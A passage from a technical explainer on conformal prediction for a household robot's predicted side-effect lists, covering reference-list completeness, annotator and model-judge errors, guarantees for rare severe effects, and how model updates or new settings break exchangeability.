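The robot must often withhold more than 22% of its lists, because 22% is enough only if the withheld lists miss every effect and the robot can identify them all. Kotte gives a sharper formula for cases where no list misses every effect, (μ − α)/(M − α), where M is the highest miss rate of any list. If the worst lists miss 60% of the effects, the robot must withhold at least 40% of its lists. If every list misses exactly 30%, it must withhold all of them, because none is better than the others.

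Identifying the bad lists is also difficult. Across the extraction, classification and question-answering tasks that Kotte tested, the models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their average loss ranged from 3% to 80%. If confidence scores don't help identify bad lists, withholding the low-scoring lists doesn't improve the rest, and the only way to meet the target is to withhold every list.

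The minimum varied widely between datasets. Averaged over five open models from 2024 and 2025, with a 10% target, it was 28% for names in news articles and 78% for a set of real questions typed into Google. It was zero for extracting data into a fixed format, because the models already met the target.

These figures apply to a guarantee about the lists the owner receives. CPQ's guarantee is weaker because it counts "everything else" as a success and averages over all cases. Under such a guarantee, a base miss rate of 30% and a target of 10% would require a warning on at least 20% of actions, rather than 22%. The two numbers are close because they differ only by a factor of 1 − α, which is 0.9 here.

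The operator can lower the minimum by reducing the base miss rate. If more draws cut it from 30% to 15%, the robot would have to withhold at least 5.6% of its lists instead of 22%. More draws can catch effects that the model generates occasionally, but for those it never generates, the operator needs a better model, a prompt that draws attention to other parts of the scene, or a description that mentions the cable behind the cupboard.

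## Who decides what the true side effects are?

All of these guarantees compare the generated list with a reference list. If nobody wrote down that the cable got wet, a generated list that omits this can still have a recall of 1. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on who made the reference lists, how thoroughly they looked, and the rule for matching two descriptions.

### Three sources of reference lists

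Experts can write the lists. For *SAFARI*, for example, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had written the analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

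High agreement shows that the annotations are consistent, but not that they are complete, since two reviewers can overlook the same hazard. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their language-model tool for this kind of hazard analysis on real analyses by engineers and researchers. If a test treats an expert analysis as complete, any valid hazard that the model names but the experts overlooked counts as a false entry. Similarly, in the kitchen example, the smell of detergent counted as a false entry because the annotators hadn't written it down, but a freshly mopped kitchen may well smell of detergent.

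A simulator can make the list instead. A program saves the state of the simulated kitchen before and after the action and reports every variable that differs, including the position of a water bowl that moved two centimetres. The report is complete for the simulated variables, just as effect axioms are complete for the facts their author chose. If the simulator models water but not electricity, it can record the wet cable but not the tripped fuse.

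The operator also has to separate the action's effects from changes that would have happened anyway, such as a cat walking across the room. This requires a second run without the action. Finally, turning thousands of changed numbers into a readable list again requires human or model judgement.

The third source is later observation, including incident reports. It can reveal slow effects and effects that nobody imagined, but someone has to notice the change, trace it to the action and report it. Incident reports come mostly from actions that went badly, so the cases they describe are not exchangeable with ordinary tasks.

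| Source | Likely to record | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| People watching the robot | Slippery floor, wet rug | Wet cable behind the cupboard |
| Simulator comparison | Exact positions of the chairs and the bowl | Anything it doesn't model, such as smells |
| Inspection the next day | Thawed food in the freezer | Slippery floor, which has dried |

Combining the sources fills some of the gaps, though an effect can escape all three.

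### What 90% recall can mean

Suppose a set of tasks has 100 true side effects, and the annotators record 70 of them. If the generated lists contain 90% of the recorded effects, they contain 63. They may also contain from none to all of the 30 unrecorded effects, so their recall of all true effects is between 63% and 93%.

If r is the share of true effects that the annotators record, c is the lists' recall of those, and u is their recall of the unrecorded ones, then

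recall of all true effects = r·c + (1 − r)·u.

Suppose 70% of a drug's true side effects are recorded (r = 0.7) and the model names 90% of those (c = 0.9). The model names 90% of all true side effects only if it also names 90% of the unrecorded ones. If it names only half of the unrecorded ones, the total is 78%. Calibration measures c but provides no information about u, the share of unrecorded effects the model names.

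The gap is wider for complete lists. If every task has five true effects and the annotators record each one independently with probability 0.7, only 17% of the reference lists are complete (0.7⁵). Even if 90% of the generated lists contain everything on their reference lists, as few as 7% might contain every true effect. This happens if the 10% that fail all have complete reference lists and every generated list with an incomplete reference list misses an unrecorded effect.

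### When annotators and models miss the same things

Recall near the lower end of the range is plausible because annotators and models often have the same information. If both work from a camera image that doesn't show the cable, neither is likely to mention it. Models also learn largely from text written by people, who tend to write about the changes they notice. Annotators and models could miss even more of the same side effects if a model drafts the reference list and annotators only correct it.

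Measured recall can exceed true recall even if the annotators and the model don't influence each other. Suppose 60 of the 100 true effects are obvious and 40 are hidden. The annotators record all the obvious effects and 10 of the hidden ones. The model names all the obvious effects, 30% of the hidden effects the annotators recorded, and 30% of those they missed. It therefore names 63 of the 70 recorded effects, for a measured recall of 90%, but only 72 of the 100 true effects.

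Missing effects can also lower the threshold. In calibration for complete lists, the kitchen's score is 0.95 because of the water bowl. If the annotators overlook the bowl, the score drops to 0.78, the wet cable's score. Removing an effect from a reference list never raises the task's score, so omissions can't raise the threshold. If the threshold drops, the new lists may be too short to include even the effects that the annotators usually record.

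### Why results on label noise are less reassuring here

Some research suggests that conformal prediction works well even when some labels are wrong. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on around 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. The model often gives a wrong label a low probability, so the label gets a high nonconformity score and raises the threshold. This makes the sets larger than necessary, but they remain valid.

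In the later journal version, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, proved a condition under which this works. Let S be the score of the correct label and S̃ the score of the recorded one. Coverage of the correct label is at least 1 − α if

P(S̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(S ≤ t) for every t.

The reassuring result requires errors that tend to raise the scores. When the operator calibrates for complete lists, omissions from a reference list can only lower them, so the result doesn't apply to annotators who overlook side effects. It may apply to annotators who write down effects that never happened.

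Another simulation in the 2022 paper is closer to the problem of overlooked effects. With ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, random errors raised coverage from 90% to about 94%, but coverage fell when the errors relabelled the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues compare this to annotators marking a rare abnormal case as normal in medical data. An annotator who records nothing unusual when a cable gets wet makes much the same mistake.

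Correcting for label noise requires some knowledge of the errors. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on the scores, and that practical corrections need assumptions about how the errors arise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that correct labels would have given if the operator knows the noise level. The method assumes that an error depends on the true label but not on the image. For side effects, the equivalent assumption would be that annotators are as likely to overlook a wet cable in the middle of the floor as one behind a cupboard.

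### When do two descriptions match?

Even a complete reference list needs a matching rule. Suppose the reference list contains "someone may slip" and the generated list contains "the floor is wet". A reviewer who reads the second would probably think of the first, so the two arguably match. But the same reasoning could match "a cable is wet" with "the food in the freezer thaws", and few reviewers who read about the wet cable would foresee the thawed food.

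Hu and colleagues tested how much the rule for accepting an answer matters in their trivia experiments with MiRD, the method that separates sampling failure from wrongful removal. They varied the similarity score a sampled answer needed to count as acceptable. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B produced no acceptable answer.

| Similarity cut-off | Failures with 5 samples | Failures with 20 samples |
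|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.55 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.60 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.65 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 13.5% | 7.6% |

With the same model and data and five samples, the failure rate was more than twelve times as high at a cut-off of 0.70 as at 0.50. Relaxing the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.60 reduced failures more than drawing 15 extra samples did. The statistical bound held on average at every cut-off, so an operator could report a valid limit of either 1.1% or 13.6%, depending on the cut-off. A guarantee means little unless the operator also states the matching rule, and an operator who chose the rule after seeing these results could easily report a flattering number.

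Hu and colleagues also tried a logical rule, under which two answers match if at least one follows from the other and neither contradicts the other. With five samples, the model failed on 17.8% of questions. This was the strictest rule on trivia, but it would accept vague side effects. "Something in the kitchen gets wet" follows from "the cable gets wet", so the two would match. An operator could prevent this by requiring the reference effect to follow from the generated entry. "The cable behind the cupboard gets wet" would then still match "the cable gets wet", but the vague statement wouldn't.

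### When the judge is a model

Checking hundreds of lists by hand is slow, so an operator may use a language model to judge the matches. If the judge misses a real match, measured recall is too low and calibration produces longer lists than necessary. If it accepts a false match, measured recall is too high and the guarantee may fail.

False matches become more common as lists grow, because the judge compares each reference effect with every entry. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs, independently. For an effect missing from a four-entry list, the chance of at least one false match is about 4%. With 40 entries, it is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the 40-entry lists contain 85% of the reference effects, their measured recall is about 90%, because the judge also counts about a third of the missing 15% as found. Adding irrelevant entries would raise measured recall further.

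Published checks of model judges don't always measure this kind of error. Wu and colleagues compared a model judge with certified safety engineers on 180 outputs and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95, which is good evidence that the judge ranks outputs much as the engineers do. But a judge that scored every output one point too high would still have a perfect rank correlation, and calibration depends on the actual level of recall.

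In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, GPT-4o served as an independent judge of the scoring of five runs of the paper's hazard-analysis system. Across 270 judgements, its agreement with the original scoring was only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's judgements supported the paper's finding that there was no trend across the runs, but they gave different absolute counts, which a recall guarantee depends on.

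An operator can estimate the judge's errors by checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. Let f be the share of missing effects that the judge wrongly accepts, and g the share of listed effects that it wrongly rejects. If M is the measured recall, then

true recall = (M − f)/(1 − f − g).

With M = 0.90, f = 0.33 and g = 0, this gives 0.85 again. The correction is only an estimate, and the operator has to check f separately for short and long lists.

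### One effect or several?

Recall also depends on how finely the annotators divide the effects. The table shows how the original kitchen list's recall varies when the same changes are divided differently.

| Change to the reference list | Effects on the list | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Merge the wet rug and wet cable into "things on the floor got wet" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Count each of four moved chairs separately | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
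| Add the tripped fuse, the warm freezer and the thawed food | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |

The generated list is the same in every row and omits the cable. Written instructions can reduce this problem if they specify when annotators should merge effects and how far to follow a chain of consequences. The operator has to finalize the instructions before calibration and leave them unchanged afterwards.

Leaving the division to a model could make the reference lists very uneven. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared models from five companies on the same kind of safety analysis and found that their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. Measured coverage also rose with how much text the models produced, and most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

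### How complete are models' hazard lists?

The most useful evidence would be the share of hazards on a thorough expert list that a model's list also includes (its recall). A limited search up to October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports this number, though one may exist.

For the SAFARI benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, structured descriptions of driving situations and asked them to identify the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. A model judge compared their answers with engineers' answers and scored them from 0 to 1. With three worked examples in the prompt, all nine scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of causes leading to the hazardous event.

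The difference makes sense because the description already lists the other road users, so a model can largely copy them. To explain the event, it has to work out what unwanted drive force would do on that road at that speed. Listing side effects requires the same kind of reasoning. In the errors they examined, Wu and colleagues found that models often left out critical circumstances.

These scores don't measure recall, because each case has one reference description of the hazard and the malfunction is the same in all 3,000 cases. The benchmark tests whether a model can describe a given problem, but not how many different problems it would find on its own.

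### Using several annotators

Several annotators will usually notice more side effects than one annotator would, but how many reach the reference list depends on how the operator combines their lists. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of noticing the wet cable. If the reference list includes only effects that at least two of them recorded, it includes the cable 22% of the time. If it includes everything that anyone recorded, it includes the cable 66% of the time. Including everything also lets in more mistakes, but a second check can remove those.

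Majority votes also cause problems in medicine. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* describes a system for classifying skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. When the system used the experts' top choice as the only right answer and aimed for 72% coverage, it ignored their disagreement and produced sets that were too small. Its coverage of the experts' full range of opinions was about 10 percentage points too low on average.

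The paper's solution is to draw a label at random for each calibration case, giving more weight to the conditions that experts found more plausible. With one draw per case, the usual 1 − α guarantee holds. Several draws make the threshold less dependent on chance, but repeated copies of one case are not exchangeable with a new case, so the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. Coverage in the experiments still stayed close to the target. Using part of the calibration data for an extra correction restores almost the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes another way to handle several labels per case, based on e-values, a different measure of statistical evidence.

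These guarantees concern what the experts would say about a new case. The skin paper states that a guarantee about the true condition is impossible if nobody observes that condition. More annotators can represent the experts' opinions better, but they can't add an effect that none of them notices.

Two annotators who work separately can provide an estimate of how many effects both have missed. Suppose one records eight effects of an action and the other records six, with four in common. The second annotator found half of the first one's effects. If the second annotator also found half of all the effects, there are about twelve in total. Together they recorded ten, so about two are missing. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the annotators work independently and that all effects are equally easy to notice. If both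 tend to overlook hidden effects, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

### Auditing a sample

An audit can measure u, the share of unrecorded effects that the generated lists contain. The operator picks some calibration tasks at random and examines them much more thoroughly, for example with moisture sensors, a second inspection the next day and a simulator.

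Suppose the audit confirms that the annotators recorded 70% of the effects, and it finds 60 that they missed. The generated lists contain 15 of these 60, so u is about 25%. If recall of the recorded effects is 90%, recall of all known effects is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.25, or about 70%. With only 60 effects, this estimate is uncertain. If the effects are independent, a 95% confidence interval for u runs from about 15% to 38%, which puts total recall between 67% and 74%, compared with the original range of 63% to 93%.

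The audit can also show that a stricter target for the recorded effects won't be enough. If the lists contained every recorded effect but still only a quarter of the unrecorded ones, total recall would be 77.5%.

It may be better to calibrate on the audited tasks alone. With 199 of them, the operator can still aim for an average miss rate of 10%, and the guarantee covers every side effect the audit can find. Adding thousands of tasks with the old reference lists would reduce the effect of chance but leave the same gaps in those lists. The auditors also need information that the original annotators didn't have. A third person watching the same video would probably miss the wet cable too, but a moisture sensor behind the cupboard could detect it.

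## Does the guarantee hold for rare and severe effects?

Average recall weights a wet cable and a moved chair equally, so a robot can meet its recall target while leaving out the same dangerous effect every time, even if the reference lists are complete.

### How an average hides a rare class

Suppose a robot carries out 100 tasks with ten side effects each, and 20 of the 1,000 effects are severe. With a 10% limit on the average miss rate, the lists can miss 100 effects, including all 20 severe ones and 80 of the 980 ordinary ones. Recall would be 90% overall and about 92% for ordinary effects, but the owner would get no warning of any severe effect.

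The general rule is simple. If a class of effects makes up a share p of all effects, and the lists miss a share m of that class, the class alone adds p·m to the overall miss rate (for lists of equal length). The other classes can't add less than zero, so a limit of α on the overall rate means that

m ≤ α/p.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the commands that software agents send to other programs, and shows that the bound can't be improved. In the paper's data, the fields that set a command's destination, such as an email's recipient or a bank account, made up about 12% of all fields. An overall error limit of 1% would allow errors in up to about 8% of those fields. For a severe class that makes up 2% of side effects, a 10% limit gives a bound of 10% divided by 2%, or 500%, which offers no protection because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

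The miss rate averages the fraction of effects missed on each task, so one missed effect on a list of twenty raises it a quarter as much as one on a list of five. If severe effects mostly occur in complicated tasks with long lists, the average is even less sensitive to missing them.

A target for complete lists gives more protection. If 90% of the lists must be complete, at most ten of the 100 can have gaps. If 20 tasks each have one severe effect, the lists can miss at most half of the severe effects. But if the severe effects all occur in the same ten tasks, the lists can miss all of them.

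Misses are also likely to concentrate in this way, because a model may well give low ratings to effects that people rarely write about.

### Why no method can promise this for each case

The owner might ask for a guarantee that holds for each kitchen instead of on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients on average but wrong for everyone under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. A 24-year-old patient would want a guarantee for their own case.

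Vovk proved that such a guarantee is useless without further assumptions. The basic method uses one marked effect per task and a fixed menu of candidates. If the list must contain the marked effect with 80% probability in every kitchen, whatever the distribution of the data, then each candidate must appear on the list at least 80% of the time. With a menu of 400 candidates, the average list would have at least 320 entries.

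The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some range of kitchens, the method lists "the ceiling gets wet" less than 80% of the time.

1. Narrow the range until it is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains no kitchen from it.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, in these kitchens, mopping always wets the ceiling and annotators always mark that effect.
3. The calibration records look the same in both worlds, so the method writes the same lists in both.
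4. In the second world, the lists for these kitchens omit the marked effect more than 20% of the time, so the guarantee fails.

The owner can't tell from the records which world the robot is in. A method whose guarantee holds in both worlds has to list the wet ceiling at least 80% of the time, and the same argument applies to every other candidate. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves the equivalent result for numerical predictions, where the prediction interval has to be infinitely long.

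The argument depends on kitchens never repeating exactly. Vovk notes that if a robot mops the same factory floor every night under identical conditions, a method can rely on the records of that exact case alone. It also helps to assume that similar kitchens have similar side effects, because the owner can then learn about a new kitchen from the ones most like it, given enough data. Hidden hazards break this assumption, because two kitchens can look the same in a photograph when only one has a cable behind the cupboard.

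Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. An ordinary guarantee with an error rate of αδ achieves this, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, the overall coverage must be 99.5%. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2%, it must be 99.8%, which requires at least 499 calibration tasks and probably very long lists.

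The paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution when cases never repeat. The requirement covers every possible group, including one made up of the cases where the method fails.

This obstacle remains. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes it as a fundamental limit, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) calls it "partially bypassed" by methods that adopt a weaker definition of the guarantee. These definitions work because the operator chooses a limited number of groups in advance. Lei and Wasserman point out that a group with positive probability supplies repeated observations, which a single kitchen doesn't.

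### A separate threshold for each class

The most direct solution is to calibrate each severity class separately. Vovk proves that this keeps the error rate within the chosen limit in every class. He tested it on a spam filter with a 5% target and 999 calibration messages. Averaged over eight runs, a single threshold gave error rates of 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%, but the filter labelled more messages as possibly either kind (1.2%, up from 0.4%).

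For side effects, the operator could combine this idea with conformal risk control.

1. Before calibrating, define the classes, for example "danger to people" and "everything else", and write a rule that assigns any described effect to one of them.
2. For each class, select the calibration tasks whose reference lists contain at least one effect of that class.
3. On those tasks, find the lowest threshold that keeps the miss rate for the class within its limit.
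4. For a new task, compare each candidate with the threshold for its own class.

In the kitchen example, the slippery floor and the wet cable are dangers. With a threshold of 0.80 for dangers and 0.35 for everything else, the list contains the slippery floor, the wet cable, the wet rug and the moved chairs. It leaves out the smell of detergent, which a single threshold of 0.80 would have included. So a cautious threshold for dangers doesn't have to fill the list with trivial, doubtful effects.

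The resulting guarantee resembles the sensitivity of a medical test, which is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. Among tasks that cause a danger, the lists miss at most the chosen share of dangers on average. The owner doesn't need to know beforehand which tasks these are. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

The sorting rule can also make mistakes. If a program files the wet cable under "everything else", it compares the cable with the wrong threshold. The operator can allow for this by counting a danger as found only if it appears in the danger section of the list. Misfiled dangers then count as misses during calibration, which adjusts the threshold to compensate.

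### How many cases a class needs

The worst-case term in conformal risk control is 1/(n+1). When the operator calibrates a class r on its own, n becomes n_r, the number of calibration tasks that contain the class. Even if the lists missed nothing in those tasks, the lowest miss rate the operator could certify would be

1/(n_r + 1).

A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 tasks that contain the class. With exactly 99, the lists must include every effect of the class in every task. If the model fails to generate any of these effects in a task, no threshold meets the limit. With 199 tasks, the limit allows one complete miss.

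The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen tasks an operator would have to record to find enough cases.

| Share of tasks that contain the class | For a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 95 | 495 |
| 2% | 450 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 19,000 | 99,000 |

These are minimums for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the threshold actually in use meets a 1% limit, the owner needs 299 cases without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Vovk advises avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

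Rahman and colleagues ran into this problem with credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They had between 0 and 22 calibration cases for this class, depending on the model and the random split of the data. The lowest error rate they could have certified averaged 6.7% for the model with the most cases and 63.6% for the model with the fewest, against a target of 1%. Combining all six models gave about 91 cases, which would have supported a limit of about 3%, but a 1% limit with 95% confidence needed about 300. Destination fields were much more common, with 145 to 531 cases per model, which was enough for a 1% limit.

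Effects of the same event also can't be counted as independent cases. Three cables wetted by one burst pipe, for example, provide much less evidence than three separate accidents. Rahman and colleagues warn that counting related fields separately can overstate the sample size, and suggest keeping one field at random from each run or using the run's worst result. Computing one miss rate per task avoids the problem.

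Tightening the overall limit takes more calibration data than setting a separate threshold for severe effects. In the example with 20 severe effects among 1,000, a 1% limit for the severe class would require an overall miss rate of at most 0.02%. This takes at least 4,999 calibration tasks, compared with about 495 for a separate threshold, and the lists would also have to include nearly every ordinary effect.

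### Giving severe effects more weight

Another approach keeps a single threshold but makes severe effects count for more in the miss rate. The operator gives each effect a weight, adds up the weights of the missed effects and divides by the total weight of the reference list. If the wet cable has a weight of 10 and the other four effects of mopping each have a weight of 1, a list that misses the cable and the water bowl has a weighted miss rate of 11/14, or 0.79, instead of 0.4. Conformal risk control still applies, because the weighted rate lies between 0 and 1 and never rises when the model's list grows.

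A limit on the average weighted miss rate protects against missed severe effects less than it seems to. The table uses the earlier example of 100 tasks with ten effects each, where 20 of the tasks have one severe effect. It shows how many of those 20 severe effects the lists can miss when the limit is 10%.

| Weight of a severe effect | Cost of missing it in one task | Severe effects the lists can miss |
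|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 19 of 20 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 10 of 20 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 10 of 20 |

However large its weight, a missed severe effect can't raise a task's loss above 1, and the 10% limit allows a total loss of 10 across the 100 tasks. The 80 tasks without a severe effect raise that total, which allows more errors in the 20 that have one. The operator would also have to justify the weights, for example the claim that a wet cable is ten times as bad as a wet rug.

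Rahman and colleagues tested several losses of this kind, including some that gave more weight to risky or rare fields. They wanted an error rate of at most 1% for destination fields. With a single threshold, every loss either led to a higher error rate for at least one model, 21.2% in one case, or blocked so much that one model completed only 0.4% of its tasks. Separate thresholds kept the error rate at 0.3% or below for all six models, but the agents completed only 9% to 15% of their tasks, as estimated from recorded runs.

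Weights are still useful for deciding which errors matter most once each severe class has a limit of its own.

### Guarantees for chosen groups of tasks

Besides a guarantee for each severity class of effects, an owner may want one for certain kinds of task, such as those in kitchens, those that use water and those near electrical equipment. Mopping a kitchen floor can belong to all three groups, but Vovk's method allows only one category per case.

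*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) introduced a method for overlapping groups. Its threshold is a base value plus an adjustment for each group the task belongs to. The method fits these adjustments to the calibration scores with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. It also includes the new case in the fit, trying possible values for its unknown score, because quantile regression on the calibration cases alone can fall well short of the target coverage.

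For every group G in the chosen family, coverage then satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups)/((n+1)·P(G)),

where P(G) is the share of tasks in the group. The lower limit holds however rare the group is, but the upper one becomes loose. With 999 calibration tasks and five groups, coverage exceeds the target by at most one percentage point in a group with half of all tasks. In a group with 2% of them, the bound is 25 points. For a 90% target, that leaves room for lists that contain every candidate. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 1 − α in each group.

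The family of groups must also be fairly simple. Barber and colleagues show that if its groups can pick out almost any combination of cases, the earlier impossibility result applies again.

These groups have to be defined using information available before the robot acts. A guarantee can cover tasks near electrical equipment, but not tasks that will wet a cable, because nobody can identify those beforehand. A class threshold does cover these tasks, because it applies to the candidate effect instead of the task. Neither approach covers a group that nobody has defined.

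Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the group method to text from language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and the researchers removed doubtful claims with a filter like Mohri and Hashimoto's. They sorted the people into five groups by page views in a month, from under 100 to over a million. A biography passed if it had at most three false claims after filtering.

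Cherian and colleagues report that with one threshold for everybody, filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when they were about obscure people, who were probably underrepresented in the model's training data. Using a separate threshold for each popularity group brought every group's error rate close to the target by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

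To prevent omissions from a list of side effects, the correction would instead lengthen the list for unfamiliar tasks. The result still supports the worry about averages, because the model's scores were least reliable on the subjects where its knowledge was probably weakest. The scores from a robot's model could likewise be unreliable for unusual equipment or rare accidents.

Cherian and colleagues also let the promised level vary from case to case. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the method reported levels between 50% and 85%, which closely matched the measured rates. A robot could similarly report only a 60% chance that its list is complete, instead of adding hundreds of entries to reach 90%. The owner could then decide whether to inspect the room first.

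### Pooling rare classes

When a class has too few cases, the operator can calibrate it together with others. Rahman and colleagues pooled the credentials class with two high-risk classes that were more common. The pool had enough cases to support a 1% limit for every model, and no credential errors occurred in the tests.

But the limit applies only to the pool as a whole, so the same averaging problem remains within it. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit for the pool would still allow errors in 20% of them. Rahman and colleagues therefore say that their method controlled credential errors in the experiments but didn't certify a limit for them.

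An owner could pool wet cables with gas leaks and spilled bleach as "dangers to people". This works well if all three are about equally hard for the model to predict. The guarantee holds for the pool whether or not they are, so it can't be used to check this. If the pool has 300 bleach spills and three wet cables, the result mostly reflects how well the model predicts bleach spills.

For a very rare class, it may be better not to filter at all. An owner with records of nine electrical hazards can have the program list every electrical hazard the model generates, whatever its score. The filter then can't remove any, but the model may still fail to generate some. Even if the model generated all nine recorded hazards, the lowest average miss rate the owner could certify would be 10%, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true miss rate would be 28%.

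### Staging the missing cases

The owner could also create the missing cases, for example by putting cables on the floor in 99 test kitchens and letting the robot mop. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what the staging changes.

The guarantee for wet cables holds even if they become far more common in the calibration set than in real homes, because a class threshold uses only the cases of its own class. With a single threshold for all effects, the guarantee would depend on how often each class occurs. Searching old records for every real case with a wet cable is therefore safe, as long as the search doesn't favour the obvious ones.

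Staging is a problem when the staged cables differ from real ones. Exchangeability within the class requires that nobody could tell a staged case from a real one by its score. But people setting up a test tend to put the cable where the camera can see it, while the cables that cause accidents may be behind a cupboard. The model gives the visible cables low scores, so the threshold is too low and the lists miss more real cables than the limit allows. Making 99 variations of one real accident has a similar flaw, because the variations mostly show how the model handles that accident.

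The guarantee still holds if the staged cases tend to have higher scores than real ones, as it does with some kinds of label noise. An owner who stages cases should therefore make them hard, with cables that are partly hidden or missing from the written description of the room.

A few real cases can serve as a check on the staged ones. Suppose the owner has 99 staged cases and nine real ones. If the two kinds were exchangeable, the real scores would be spread evenly among the staged ones, and all nine would exceed the staged median less than 0.3% of the time. If all nine did exceed it, the owner should discard the staged set or make it harder. An even spread would be encouraging, but nine cases are too few to rule out a smaller difference, and a 1% limit allows very little difference.

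## How does an acting agent violate the exchangeability assumption?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks. A robot that works in people's homes can break this assumption by moving to new places, receiving software updates, changing the room as it works and choosing its own next action. The program still applies the old threshold and returns a list, but the list may no longer have the promised recall, and the owner gets no warning.

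### New homes, tools and tasks

Suppose the owner calibrated the robot on 199 tasks in tiled kitchens and now sends it to mop a workshop with a wooden floor and several extension leads. The model may rank side effects less well there. The owner can't tell from the 199 records whether it does, or by how much, because none comes from a workshop.

If the calibration set had included some workshops, sending the robot to more of them would be covariate shift, meaning that the mix of situations changes but each situation still leads to the same effects at the same rates. A new tool can change the effects themselves. If the owner replaces water with a solvent, mopping the same floor now produces fumes and may strip the varnish. If the description is still only "mop the floor", the model receives the same input and writes the same list, although the true list is now longer.

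The guarantee for KnowNo, the planner that asks for help, has the same limitation. In simulation, Ren and colleagues used a separate distribution of scenarios for each type of ambiguity. With an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 18% of trials when instructions used unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, but in 69% when they were vague about location. A threshold calibrated on unusual names would probably be too low for vague locations, where several options look equally good and the right one gets a smaller share of the probability.

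### A new model version or prompt

Updating the model can break the guarantee even if the robot never leaves the kitchen, because the threshold is valid only for scores from the model used to set it. In this invented example, the owner replaces the model but keeps the old threshold of 0.71.

| Candidate effect | On the reference list | Old model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | yes | 0.04 | 0.45 |
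| Wet rug | yes | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Moved chairs | yes | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Wet cable | yes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Water bowl out of place | yes | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Smell of detergent | no | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The new model is better because it ranks all five true effects above the false one. A threshold of 0.85 would give a complete list with no false entries. But it also gives more cautious ratings, so the old threshold keeps only the slippery floor and the wet rug, and recall falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

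The calibration scores have to come from the model in use. A new prompt, different sampling settings or a new object detector can shift the scores, just as a new model can. An operator who uses a model through a company's servers may not know that it has changed. Once the operator knows, recalibrating takes fairly little work. The old reference lists are still correct, so the operator can run the new model on the old tasks and compute a new threshold, provided that the new model hasn't trained on those tasks.

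### Steps that depend on each other

To mop a floor, the robot might move the chairs, fill a bucket, mop and then empty the bucket. What it finds at each step depends on what it did earlier, so fifty tasks with four steps each don't provide 200 exchangeable cases.

A guarantee for each step would also be too weak for the whole task. In a four-step task, if each step's prediction set independently had a 90% chance of containing the right action for that step, all four sets would do so only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

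KnowNo handles both problems by treating the whole task as one case.

1. For each calibration task, record the situation and the right action at every step.
2. Compute the score of the right action at each step, and give the task the worst of these scores.
3. Set the threshold from the task scores with the usual conformal quantile.
4. In use, apply this threshold at every step.

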